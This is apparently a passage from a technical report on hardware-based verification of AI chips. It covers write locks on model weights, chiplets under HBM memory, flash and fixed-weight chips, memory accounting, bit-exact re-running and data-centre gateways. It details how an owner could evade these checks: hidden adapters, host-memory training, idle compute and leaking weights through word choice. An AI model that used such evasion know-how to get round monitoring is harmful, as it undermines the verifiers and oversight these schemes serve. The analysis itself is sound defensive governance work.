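David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the checks, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. It forecast compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given a concerted research effort. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) emphasised agreements among several states and kept the requirement to withstand state-level attackers.

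The 2025 reports broadened the definition to include enclosures that only reveal tampering, and they also discuss parts that a third party could add to existing accelerators. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) argued that software without exploitable bugs is achievable, citing a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. Such software would help secure the guarantee processor's code but would not help against attacks on its hardware.

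Public work since then has produced parts of the system but apparently not a complete chip. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that identifies workloads from detailed measurements of power use. According to a recruitment notice by jonathan h, the company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) covered destroying a GPU when someone tampers with it. None of these parts watches writes to HBM.

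*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says full on-chip governance features are not yet available for most hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says even confidential computing, which customers can already buy, needs more research before it could serve this purpose on accelerators. In IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly backed research programme. They think purely cryptographic proofs require far too much computation for AI at present, which leaves hardware as the more practical route.

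### What each position reveals about a write

Petrie and Aarne compare several places for a guarantee processor. On an H100, they put HBM traffic at about 3 TB/s, NVLink at 900 GB/s and PCIe at 128 GB/s, counting both directions of the two links. The table applies their options to a write that changes the weights:

| Position | What it can observe | Could it block the write? |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator die, beside the memory controllers | Every write to HBM, with its address and possibly its source | Yes |
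| In the network card | Weights that arrive from other servers, and training data or gradients that pass between servers | Only if the data comes over the network |
| On a PCIe card that reads HBM | The contents of memory before and after, but not the write itself | No |
| In an interlock outside the package | Everything that enters or leaves the package | Only if the data comes from outside |
| At the base of an HBM stack | Every write that the accelerator makes to that stack | In principle |

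A processor on the accelerator die is best placed to observe writes. Its signals are hard to alter because they never leave the chip, and nobody can ship some of the chips without it because it is part of the same silicon. However, the manufacturer has to redesign the chip, and the rest of the die stays proprietary. Reprogramming a controller already on the die would be quicker but would again depend on the manufacturer's firmware.

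A PCIe card could be available much sooner. Some server trays have empty slots, and Nvidia supports direct reads of HBM by other companies' devices. But PCIe carries only 64 GB/s in one direction, so reading all 80 GB of an H100's memory takes about 1.25 seconds, and the H100 could write more than 4 TB in that time. The card would therefore act as an independent hashing device, with the same gaps between checks as any other. It also depends on the accelerator and the components in between to return the true contents of memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might fake the data returned. Nvidia's confidential computing currently blocks such direct reads.

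Petrie and Aarne see the network card as a promising place for equipment that others could retrofit. Amazon already replaces Nvidia's network cards with its own, and modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. Large training runs exchange data through the card, so monitoring it would reveal a lot about work that spans many servers. The card can also read HBM directly, with the same limitations as the PCIe card.

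An interlock is a component that all data and instructions must pass through on their way to the accelerator. It can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the verifier needs to know less about the chip's internals. It could also reject instructions that don't match an approved program. However, it must keep up with the link and may need a new version whenever the link gets faster. The interlock could sit outside the package, but Petrie and Aarne also consider putting it on the accelerator die, on a neighbouring chiplet (a small die in the same package) or in the HBM.

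Encryption costs vary with position too. The earlier figure of 11% for HBM comes from an order-of-magnitude estimate that each byte takes about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate, while an H100 can perform $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ simple operations a second:

$$\frac{3\times10^{12}\times 75}{1.98\times10^{15}} \approx 11\%$$

The same calculation gives about 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if their leaders strongly supported the scheme. Encrypting all HBM traffic would therefore be hard to justify in most cases. An enclosure around the whole package would largely remove the need for this encryption, because the HBM would already be inside.

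### Training that stays inside the package

Monitoring hardware outside the accelerator package cannot directly observe weight updates during training. A training step computes the new weights on the accelerator die and writes them to HBM in the same package, so the updates cross neither PCIe nor NVLink.

Suppose an owner trains the 70-billion-weight model on eight B200s in one server. Together the chips have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, enough for the 1.12 TB of training state. Each step rewrites 980 GB of weights and optimiser data in that memory. If a step uses 4 million tokens stored at four bytes each, the server needs only 16 MB of new text from the network. A guarantee processor in the network card could monitor that text but not the 980 GB of writes, and if the owner loaded the text in advance, no training data would pass through the card during the step.

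An interlock on NVLink would do better, because the eight chips have to exchange gradients or other intermediate results when they train a model together. But a model of up to about 10 billion weights fits on one B200 together with its training state, so no gradients need to leave the package. The interlock could still inspect the training program as it arrived, but this would be reliable only if the interlock could recognise training code that the owner had tried to disguise, and if the accelerator ran the code as written.

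### Petrie's chiplet beneath the memory

Every HBM stack has several layers of DRAM on top of a base die, as Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* explains. Thousands of tiny contacts connect the base die to the rest of the package. All data the accelerator reads from or writes to the stack must pass through the base die.

*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an open-source "guarantee chiplet" that would watch memory traffic directly and could attest to several things.

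The chiplet could take snapshots of memory, as in Shavit's scheme, but it would read the memory cells directly instead of relying on the accelerator's firmware to copy the right bytes. The owner's driver therefore could not direct it to a clean copy somewhere else.

It could also record the instructions the GPU fetches. Programs are stored in HBM beside the data, so the verifier could compare what the GPU loaded with what the owner declared.

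The most ambitious use is to check a random part of the work. Suppose the owner claims that the accelerator multiplied an input $x$ by an approved weight matrix $W$ to get the output $y$:

$$y_j = \sum_i x_i W_{ij}$$

The chiplet has access to all three arrays, so it can pick a few values of $j$ at random, compute the sums and check whether they match, allowing for rounding. With 8,192 inputs, each sum takes about 16,000 operations. Checking a hundred of them takes 1.6 million, compared with about 140 billion for running the 70-billion-weight model on one token. If the accelerator had used other weights throughout, nearly every sum would be wrong, and the first few checks would reveal it.

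Petrie also wants the chiplet to check random data transfers. Correct sums show only that the declared computation took place, but the chiplet would also detect traffic from undeclared computations, which the owner would have to explain. Together, these checks could come closer to verifying the use claim than a lock or a hash, neither of which shows what the chip computed.

In practice, the checks would be more complicated than in this example because serving software often combines several operations so that intermediate results stay in the caches on the accelerator die. Only the first inputs and the last outputs would then reach the chiplet, which would have to recompute everything in between. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor should ideally be able to repeat the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 main processing units, or about 0.5% of its computing power. If the chiplet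 picked a unit at random each time, it would need about 880 checks for a 99% chance of catching a single unit that was always cheating, but only one or two if all the units were cheating.

Petrie gives three main reasons for this position: the chiplet has direct access to memory, the HBM standard would let the same design work with several leading accelerators, and the stack above makes the chiplet hard to reach. The verifier would not need to trust the accelerator die. This is a large advantage over a firmware lock, whose reports come from the chip being checked.

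In *Security Helper Chiplets*, Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh propose a separate, shared chiplet for security monitoring. They argue that security features built into a large chip compete with its other functions for space and resources, which a separate chiplet could avoid. This supports the general approach, but a chiplet under HBM would also have to handle hundreds of gigabytes a second without slowing the memory.

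### What refusing or counting writes would add

Petrie proposes the chiplet for observing traffic and attesting to it. The chiplet's position suggests it could also enforce a lock or keep a write log. The discussion of this extension below is inference, not part of Petrie's proposal.

The chiplet could lock the weights by keeping lock bits for the 2 MB pages in its stack, as a firmware lock might, and discarding any write to a locked page. DRAM normally sends no reply to a write, so the accelerator would continue as if the write had succeeded. The chiplet would therefore need another way to report discarded writes, to alert honest operators to bugs and give the verifier a record.

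It could also record the write counts and timestamps described earlier, with a separate circuit for each memory channel. If an H100's memory traffic is split among five stacks, each chiplet would have to handle at most 670 GB/s.

The chiplet could also hash the locked areas, which would provide the independent hashing device that continuous random checks need. An 8.75 GB shard spread over five stacks puts 1.75 GB in each. If hashing used 1% of a stack's bandwidth, one pass would take about a quarter of a second.

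Accelerators spread neighbouring pieces of data across several memory stacks so that they can read them at the same time. Each chiplet would therefore hold scattered fragments of every weight matrix, and the verifier would need reference hashes for each stack, not just each shard. The chiplets would also have to synchronise the end of a load, or an owner could change one stack after the others had locked.

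The chiplet would miss some data. The caches on the accelerator die can hold a very small adapter, since one with two million weights needs 28 MB for its weights and optimiser data. Host memory is a more serious gap. An owner could store undeclared weights there, update them with the CPU, and send them to the accelerator at each step. Moving 140 GB over sixteen PCIe links takes about 0.14 seconds, which is negligible in a training step that lasts minutes. The weights might pass through unlocked parts of HBM, but the chiplet would register them only as working data. A lock on the approved weights would be unaffected, so detecting this would require the fuller checks of computations and transfers that Petrie proposes.

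### Tapping the links and redesigning the base

Adding a monitor to finished accelerators would be much easier than changing how factories build them, but Baker and colleagues, in their study for RAND, expect tapping links at chip level to be very difficult. Each HBM stack, for example, has 1,024 data lines, or 2,048 in newer designs, running through microscopic contacts inside a sealed package. Attaching a probe would require opening the package and connecting to a great many of these lines without disturbing signals that switch billions of times a second.

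This is an argument against retrofitting a tap, but Petrie's chiplet would go into the stack during assembly. Manufacturers would still have to add a layer to a stack whose height and temperature they already control tightly, and pass every signal through that layer.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the tap to the edge of the data centre, and their design doesn't rely on any processor that both sides must trust. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, let the owner check what the verifier's equipment sends. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In a pessimistic example with 100,000 GPUs, storing a year of output would take 1,260 petabytes of disks costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. However, the tap would miss every write to HBM. By itself, it makes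 the results of undeclared training harder to export but does not prevent the training.

The base of the HBM stack is also changing, with mixed consequences for Petrie's idea. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) describe custom base dies as a revolutionary change arriving with HBM4, the generation after the memory on the H100 and B200. They report plans involving Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI. One change moves memory-controller functions from the accelerator to the base die. Marvell offers a custom design, developed with the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. According to Marvell's *Custom HBM Compute Architecture*, the design makes up to 25% more area available for computing and cuts the memory interface's power use by 70%.

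If chip designers are already adding their own circuits to the base die, they could add a guarantee circuit there too, which would avoid the extra layer. But the accelerator's designer may also design the base die and want to keep its details secret. The verifier could then no longer assume that the memory was independent of the accelerator it was supposed to monitor. A chiplet that relies on a common standard would also be less portable if every customer had a different base die.

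Moving computation into the memory would create another difficulty. Semiconductor Engineering's *Replacing GPU Compute Dies With PNM-Enabled HBM Cubes For Long-Context Decode Attention* reports on a research design, by several universities with Nvidia and Samsung, that replaces GPU dies with HBM stacks containing their own processors. A processor inside the stack could change weights without sending anything through a chiplet beneath it. The chiplet would miss those changes, just as a network card today misses changes that don't pass through it. A guarantee circuit would have to sit between the DRAM and every processor that could write to it.

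### Waiting for the old chips to become obsolete

Even a finished design would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add guarantee hardware to all leading accelerators, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work in earnest. If they started in December 2026, it would end between mid-2030 and late 2034, long after the 2027 deployment that Petrie and Aarne wanted.

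The second part of the estimate assumes that computing power keeps growing quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite a figure from the research institute Epoch AI that installed Nvidia computing power grows 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, today's installed chips would make up about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If growth slowed, the old chips would matter for longer.

If older chips make up 4% of a stock equivalent to 10 million chips, they are equivalent to 400,000 chips, far more than an owner needs for fine-tuning. An agreement that relied on built-in hardware would have to account for the older chips another way, such as by inspecting them, retrofitting them or switching them off.

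Retrofitted network cards and PCIe devices could arrive sooner because they don't require a new accelerator. They could be used until new accelerators are in place, but mainly to monitor traffic between machines and sample memory. Hardware positioned to monitor every write takes the longest to deploy.

### Flash memory for weights

A verifier might prefer memory that is difficult to rewrite over writable memory that has to be watched. Chip makers already have a commercial reason to build such memory for inference, where the weights take up a lot of space and rarely change.

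High-bandwidth flash stacks flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, much as HBM stacks DRAM. A stack may hold 512 to 1,024 GB, compared with 32 to 64 GB for HBM, at a projected speed of about 1 TB/s. ServeTheHome describes a comparison by Oxmiq Labs in which an accelerator with only this memory had 4 TB instead of 288 GB, but its peak bandwidth fell from 22 to 12.8 TB/s. Reading the 70 GB model would take 5.5 milliseconds instead of 3.2.

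Flash has to erase a whole block of cells before writing new values, which takes much longer than reading, so undeclared weights would be slower to load and remove. Flash controllers also count how often they erase each block to spread the wear evenly. If a guarantee processor could read and sign those counts, they would serve as a write log. Ordinary flash chips also have a pin that disables writing and erasing. If high-bandwidth flash kept that feature, a guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure could control the pin and allow writes only for approved loads.

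Flash survives a limited number of writes, but enough for a substantial amount of training. Eight accelerators with 4 TB of flash each have 32 TB in total. If every cell survived 3,000 rewrites, they could absorb 96,000 TB of writes, enough for about 98,000 training steps at 980 GB each. At 4 million tokens per step, that covers almost 400 billion tokens. Pretraining a large model takes many times more tokens, but fine-tuning would usually use up only a fraction of the flash's lifetime.

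The larger problem is that the accelerator still needs fast writable memory for its key-value cache and intermediate results. If HBM beside the flash provided that memory, the owner could use it for training. Flash would make the approved weights easier to protect, but it would not settle whether the accelerator is used only as claimed.

Flash has enough capacity to hold all the experts of a large model, so an operator would no longer have to move them in from host memory. That would remove one source of innocent writes. But Oxmiq also considered using HBM as a cache for the most frequently used experts, which would bring such writes back. In its simulations, caching helped only with small batches or when the server grouped similar requests together. Operators who mostly run large, mixed batches might therefore leave the experts in flash.

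An honest owner loses a moderate amount of flexibility. New models can still replace old ones, but each load takes longer and adds wear. The lower bandwidth may also be a handicap with long prompts. Oxmiq found that HBM did better once the demand for bandwidth was high enough.

### Memory that forgets

Researchers at Microsoft proposed managed-retention memory in 2025, arguing that HBM has more write performance than inference needs but too little capacity and read bandwidth. Their alternative would use other types of memory cell, which would write more slowly and not keep data for years, but could store data more densely and read it more efficiently. Software would track how long each piece of data remained reliable and rewrite it before it expired.

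Slow writes would make it harder to swap models between checks, as they do with flash. But the memory would have to rewrite even unchanged weights regularly. A lock would have to allow these rewrites, and a log that recorded only the latest write would always show recent activity. The verifier would still need to confirm that each new copy matched the old one, for example by having the memory controller check its hash. This memory would therefore give the verifier less assurance than flash does, though the owner could change models more freely.

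### Weights built into the chip

Weights built into a chip's circuits need no write lock. In February 2026, the Canadian company Taalas presented its HC1 chip, which has the weights of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B built into the silicon. Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. HC1 does not use HBM, but it has some writable on-chip memory for the key-value cache and small adapters.

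The continuity claim holds for the built-in weights without repeated hashes, logs or a trustworthy clock. Once the factory has made the chip, neither a firmware update nor a stolen signing key can change the weights. The verifier only has to establish which weights the factory used and that nobody has replaced the chip. A circuit built around one model's weights also gives its owner far less ability to run another model than a general-purpose GPU does.

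Adapters are the exception, because they let the owner change the model's behaviour. An owner could train one on other hardware and load it into the chip. A verifier who wanted to confirm that the chip runs exactly the approved model would have to check the adapter memory too. That memory is small and quick to hash, but trusting the reported hash would again require a root of trust. Leaving out adapter support would avoid this problem but remove the only practical way to adjust the model after manufacture.

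Checking what the factory built could expose weights the owner wants to keep secret, because the pattern of the circuit contains them. An inspector who imaged the chip in enough detail could copy them, and the factory would know them as well. That hardly matters for Llama, whose weights are public, but it would matter a great deal for a company's best unreleased model. The owner and verifier would need to do the imaging in a facility they both trust, and to release only the result of the comparison.

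Fixed-weight chips are much less flexible than flash. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months by changing only two layers of the design, which is fast for a chip but slow compared with copying a file. At the density of HC1, a 70-billion-weight model would need about nine chips. An operator replacing the model, whether by choice or because it turned out to be dangerous, would have to buy new chips. Fixed-weight chips would suit a stable model with heavy demand, but services that change models every few months would probably stay with writable memory.

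## Whether unchanged weights show that no training took place

Weights built into a chip's circuits cannot change, yet the owner of such a chip may still be able to load a new adapter. A similar gap affects every mechanism described so far. Even if a lock or log works perfectly and the verifier trusts it, concluding that a chip did no training takes an argument like this:

1. The protected region holds the declared weights.
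2. Nothing wrote to that region during the period in question.
3. The chip took the weights for all its computations from that region.
4. No other trainable state (numbers that training could adjust) was within the chip's reach.
5. Training on this chip would have required changing the region or other trainable state within reach.

Conclusion: the chip did no training.

The argument is valid, and premises 2, 4 and 5 are enough for the conclusion. Premise 1 lets the verifier know that the model is approved. Premise 3 is the use claim, and it supports premise 4 because an owner who trains a second model has to compute with that model.

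Locks, logs and repeated hashes can establish premises 1 and 2, which together make up the continuity claim. Both premises remain true in all five cases below.

### A second model in ordinary memory

Premises 3 and 4 are false if the owner keeps an undeclared model in memory meant for the key-value cache. If eight H100s share the 70 GB model, a lock on its weights covers 11% of their 640 GB of HBM. If the owner served no customers, the other 570 GB could hold the training state of a model with about 35 billion weights, at 16 bytes per weight.

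Write protection could stop the owner from training hidden weights in the cache only if it covered the cache too, but then the chips could not generate text. Limiting the chip to one write per cache entry per conversation would not help, because the owner could write each updated copy of the hidden weights to a new address.

### An adapter beside frozen weights

Adapter training is designed to leave the base weights alone. For an input $x$, a layer with an adapter computes

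$$y = W_0x + BAx$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen weight matrix and $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's two thin matrices. If $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to $y$, the gradients for the adapter are

$$\nabla_B = g\,(Ax)^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A = B^{\top}g\,x^{\top}$$

The chip also passes $(W_0+BA)^{\top}g$ back to the previous layer. It therefore reads $W_0$ in both the forward and backward passes, but never writes to it.

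This violates premise 4, because the adapter is trainable state, and strictly speaking it also violates premise 3. Locking the base weights cannot fix the argument. The 33-million-weight adapter described earlier needs about 0.5 GB for its training state.

Training the adapter is a clear counterexample to "no training took place", but whether it is a violation depends on the agreement. Training it on 10 million tokens would take roughly $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about 22 minutes on eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. That is far below the $10^{22}$ operations at which monitoring starts in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which the same eight chips would take 36 days to reach. Shavit leaves small fine-tuning runs out of scope, and Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

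### Weights and optimiser state in host memory

An owner can keep hidden weights in host memory and let the CPU update them, so the optimiser state never has to enter HBM.

The argument is weakest at the word "reach" in premise 4, which has to cover host memory, drives and other servers on the network, as well as HBM. Locking all of host memory is no more practical than locking the cache, because the operating system needs to write to host memory. An agreement could instead limit how much host memory an inference server has. A server with 256 GB could not hold the 1.12 TB of training state for the 70-billion-weight model, but it could easily hold adapters. The limit would also burden honest operators who keep idle experts in host memory.

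### Code that reads the right weights and computes something else

A program can read the protected weights and ignore them, or add a correction before using them. Baker and colleagues give the example of code that switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. This violates premise 3. Write protection cannot prevent it, because write protection does not control what the chip does with the weights it reads.

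Altered code is not in itself training. The chip is running inference with an undeclared model as long as the correction stays fixed, but if the owner keeps adjusting the correction, it becomes an adapter that is being trained.

### A frozen model that helps to train another

The approved model can also write text that the owner uses to train a different model on other machines. In that case, premises 1 to 4 are true. If "training" means updating weights, the conclusion is also true, but the verifier learns little from it. If "training" includes contributing computation to a training run, premise 5 is false.

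A frozen chip can also compute gradients for other machines, but gradients for the approved weights are good for only one update. After that, the other machines have new weights and the frozen copy is out of date. This limit doesn't apply to generating text or training adapters. With adapters, the other machine can send the current version with each batch of data.

Restricting the links between machines would stop some of this. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups (of 128, for example) with fast connections inside each group and a slow connection to the outside that can carry text but not gradients. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* supports the idea with experiments on accelerators in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes replacing the cables between racks, which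 carry about 400 GB/s, with ones that carry perhaps 100 MB/s. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight model's gradients would then take 23 minutes to send instead of 0.35 seconds. The adapter's gradients would still take less than a second, and text would hardly be affected. Training within a single group would also remain possible.

The only full remedy is to monitor the machines that might train on the data. If every large cluster is declared and none of them trains, no large cluster is left to use the generated text. But Shavit expects some chips will have to stay exempt until someone finds a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

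### Filling the memory with known data

Memory accounting is meant to make premise 4 true by leaving no room for a second model. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitoring equipment on the network could upload enough data to fill most of a cluster's memory and then check that the cluster can return it. The data could be the approved weights or random numbers.

The key-value cache makes this difficult. Suppose the eight H100s serve up to 400 conversations at once, each 6,000 tokens long. At 164 KB per token, each conversation needs almost 1 GB of cache.

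| Use of HBM on eight H100s | Size |
|---|---|
| Approved weights | 70 GB |
| Software and intermediate results (assumed) | 50 GB |
| Cache for 400 conversations | 393 GB |
| Remainder, which the verifier fills with random data | 127 GB |
| Total | 640 GB |

With the weights locked and the remainder filled, the owner can still write to 443 GB. When demand drops to 200 conversations, 197 GB of cache is free, enough to hold two more copies of the model or the training state of a new model with about 12 billion weights.

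Training an adapter takes much less memory. The chips have to hold 0.5 GB of training state and some intermediate results for the backward pass. If they save one array of 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer for each token and recompute the rest, the intermediate results for a batch of 4,096 tokens take 5.4 GB. The owner could fit all of this in the memory that six conversations take up.

A verifier could also try to check the cache. The weights and the conversations determine what the cache contains, so a trusted machine could recompute a random selection of entries and compare them with a snapshot of memory. This would expose a large hidden model, but it would not cover the 50 GB of software and intermediate results, which is almost a hundred times the size of the adapter's training state.

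The verifier would also have to fill host memory and drives, because otherwise the owner could move the random data there and fetch it back on request. A deadline makes this harder, as in the timing tests described earlier, but nobody has shown that such a check can cover a whole rack. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, reliably wiping saved models from a rack requires erasing more than 99.99% of its memory, which may be unachievable, partly because firmware hides some of it. If a rack had 100 TB, the last 0.01% would be 10 GB, enough to train the adapter.

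### Re-running a sample of the outputs

A verifier can test premise 3 by having a trusted machine repeat some of the declared computations with the declared weights. This has been difficult because GPUs often give slightly different results for the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits. If the verifier has to tolerate small differences, an owner can hide things in them.

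*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, from June 2026, shows that most of these differences are predictable. The tests used ordinary inference software with no special settings. On seven Nvidia products, including versions of the A100, H100 and H200, ten runs of a 7-billion-weight model on a prompt of 1,134 tokens gave identical results every time. The two versions of the A100 also matched each other, as did the two versions of the H100 and the H200, but all other pairs differed. To reproduce a result exactly, the verifier needs to know five things:

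- the type of chip,
- the exact weights, in the number format that the chip used,
- how the operator split the model over chips,
- the software versions, and
- how many conversations the chip processed together in each forward pass.

The verifier does not need the same chip. A program on an ordinary CPU predicted every bit of the intermediate results in parts of a 4-billion-weight model on the A100, H100, L40 and L40S. In one test, with 4,000 tokens on an A100, it matched all 71 million values. It also reproduced full runs of the model on an A100 for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

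In one exception, Nvidia's standard library used a proprietary routine for 100 tokens on an H100, and 38% of the values in one step differed. Some software for weights stored as integers adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run, but alternative software avoided this.

The owner needs to store only a hash of one intermediate result from deep inside the model, because any change to the weights or the input would almost certainly change the hash.

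The rule for sampled memory blocks applies here too. If the owner misreports 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 random conversations gives a 96% chance of detection. Checking that many conversations a day, with 6,000 tokens each and a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would need about three server CPUs for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the overhead of imitating a GPU. However, these 3,200 conversations come from 50 batches of 64. If the owner misreports whole batches instead of scattered conversations, there are only 50 independent samples, and the chance of detection falls to about 5%.

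Exact re-running is strong evidence about the declared outputs. It would expose a hidden model that answered customers, or altered code that changed the results. It is much weaker evidence about other work on the same chip. Adding undeclared conversations to a batch often changes the rounding of the declared ones, which can reveal the undeclared work. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the chip processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. A separate training program need not affect the declared outputs at all. The paper also covers only inference, and the backward pass of training more often adds numbers in a varying order.

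### The capacity that inference leaves idle

Honest inference can leave enough arithmetic capacity unused to run a separate training program. If the eight H100s only generate text and other chips process the prompts, generating 5,000 tokens a second takes about $0.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second. The chips can perform about $8 \times 10^{15}$, so over 90% of their arithmetic capacity is idle while they wait for memory. Training needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads, so it is well suited to using that capacity.

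Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the declared work must explain nearly all the time the chips were running. But an AI chip's utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the software, so low utilisation does not prove that work was hidden. The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead allow limits on the chips' arithmetic speed. A limit set just above what text generation needs would leave little capacity for training, but it would also slow the processing of prompts.

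Electrical measurements could reveal the additional work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines this case, with training running as a second process beside declared inference. Its check learns only from recordings of the declared work and flags anything that looks different, so the verifier does not have to predict how the owner might hide training. But if the owner trains while the verifier makes those recordings, the check can learn to accept training as normal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines the same problem using a meter outside the chip, but relies on simulated power data because real data was not available.

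Monfared and colleagues suggest sending the GPU large matrix multiplications at random times. A GPU that is already busy with other matrix work should return the results late. They present a late result as an indication of use, not proof. Declared inference would also cause some delay.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Hidden training is less useful if the owner cannot get the results out. Cankaya and colleagues build on this in their June 2026 proposal for a gateway that all traffic between a data centre and the outside world must pass through. The gateway works as follows:

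1. It overwrites parts of each message's address information that the owner could use to hide data. The new values come from random numbers to which both sides contribute, so neither controls them.
2. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes. The owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the computation and checks that it gives the same output.

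The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. If the re-run check allows small rounding differences, the owner can hide about 0.1 bits in each token by slightly changing the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs generating 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a 1 TB model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

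At 0.1 bits per token, the group of eight H100s could leak 500 bits a second. At that rate, exporting the 70 GB model would take 35 years, but exporting the 66 MB adapter would take 12 days. Exact re-running could bring this leak close to zero, so the two methods are much stronger together than either is alone.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. It also depends on data having no other way out, such as radio signals or a hidden cable, and it does not limit what owners can send in. They could disguise training data as customers' prompts. If the approved model writes training data for another model, the gateway records the text, but its purpose need not be apparent from the text.

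### What write protection adds

The table compares what each method could do about four kinds of training, assuming that it works as intended.

| Method | Changing the approved weights in place | Training a second model | Training a small adapter | Producing data for training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write protection | Prevents or reveals it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Memory accounting | Reveals it if the check includes the weights | Limits the model's size | Little effect | No effect |
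| Exact re-running | Reveals it if the weights produced declared outputs | Reveals it if the model produced declared outputs | Reveals it if the adapter affected declared outputs | No effect |
| Recording input and output | Makes the result hard to export | Makes the result hard to export | Makes the result harder to export | Records the data but not its purpose |

None of these methods is enough on its own. Recording alone gives the verifier hashes of unexplained data. If the verifier re-runs the work but nothing was recorded, the owner can choose which outputs to declare. Recording and re-running together could work without write protection. Cankaya plans roughly that, with memory checks as an optional addition. Baker and colleagues still list it as an unsolved problem to show from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code.

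Memory checks could reduce one weakness of a system based on recording and re-running. An owner could train a model inside the monitored data centre, leave it there, and take it out on the day the owner quits the agreement, so nothing suspicious would pass through the gateway until then. Memory accounting makes it harder to store such a model. A lock makes that accounting easier, because the verifier need not recheck the locked region and can concentrate on the rest.

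A lock or log also covers the approved weights continuously and needs only one hash per load, whereas re-running checks only samples. This helps against accidents, outside attackers and careless cheating. It does little to hinder a determined owner, who can move the training from the locked 11% of memory to the other 89% just by changing software. If an agreement can include only some of these methods, it should drop write protection first.
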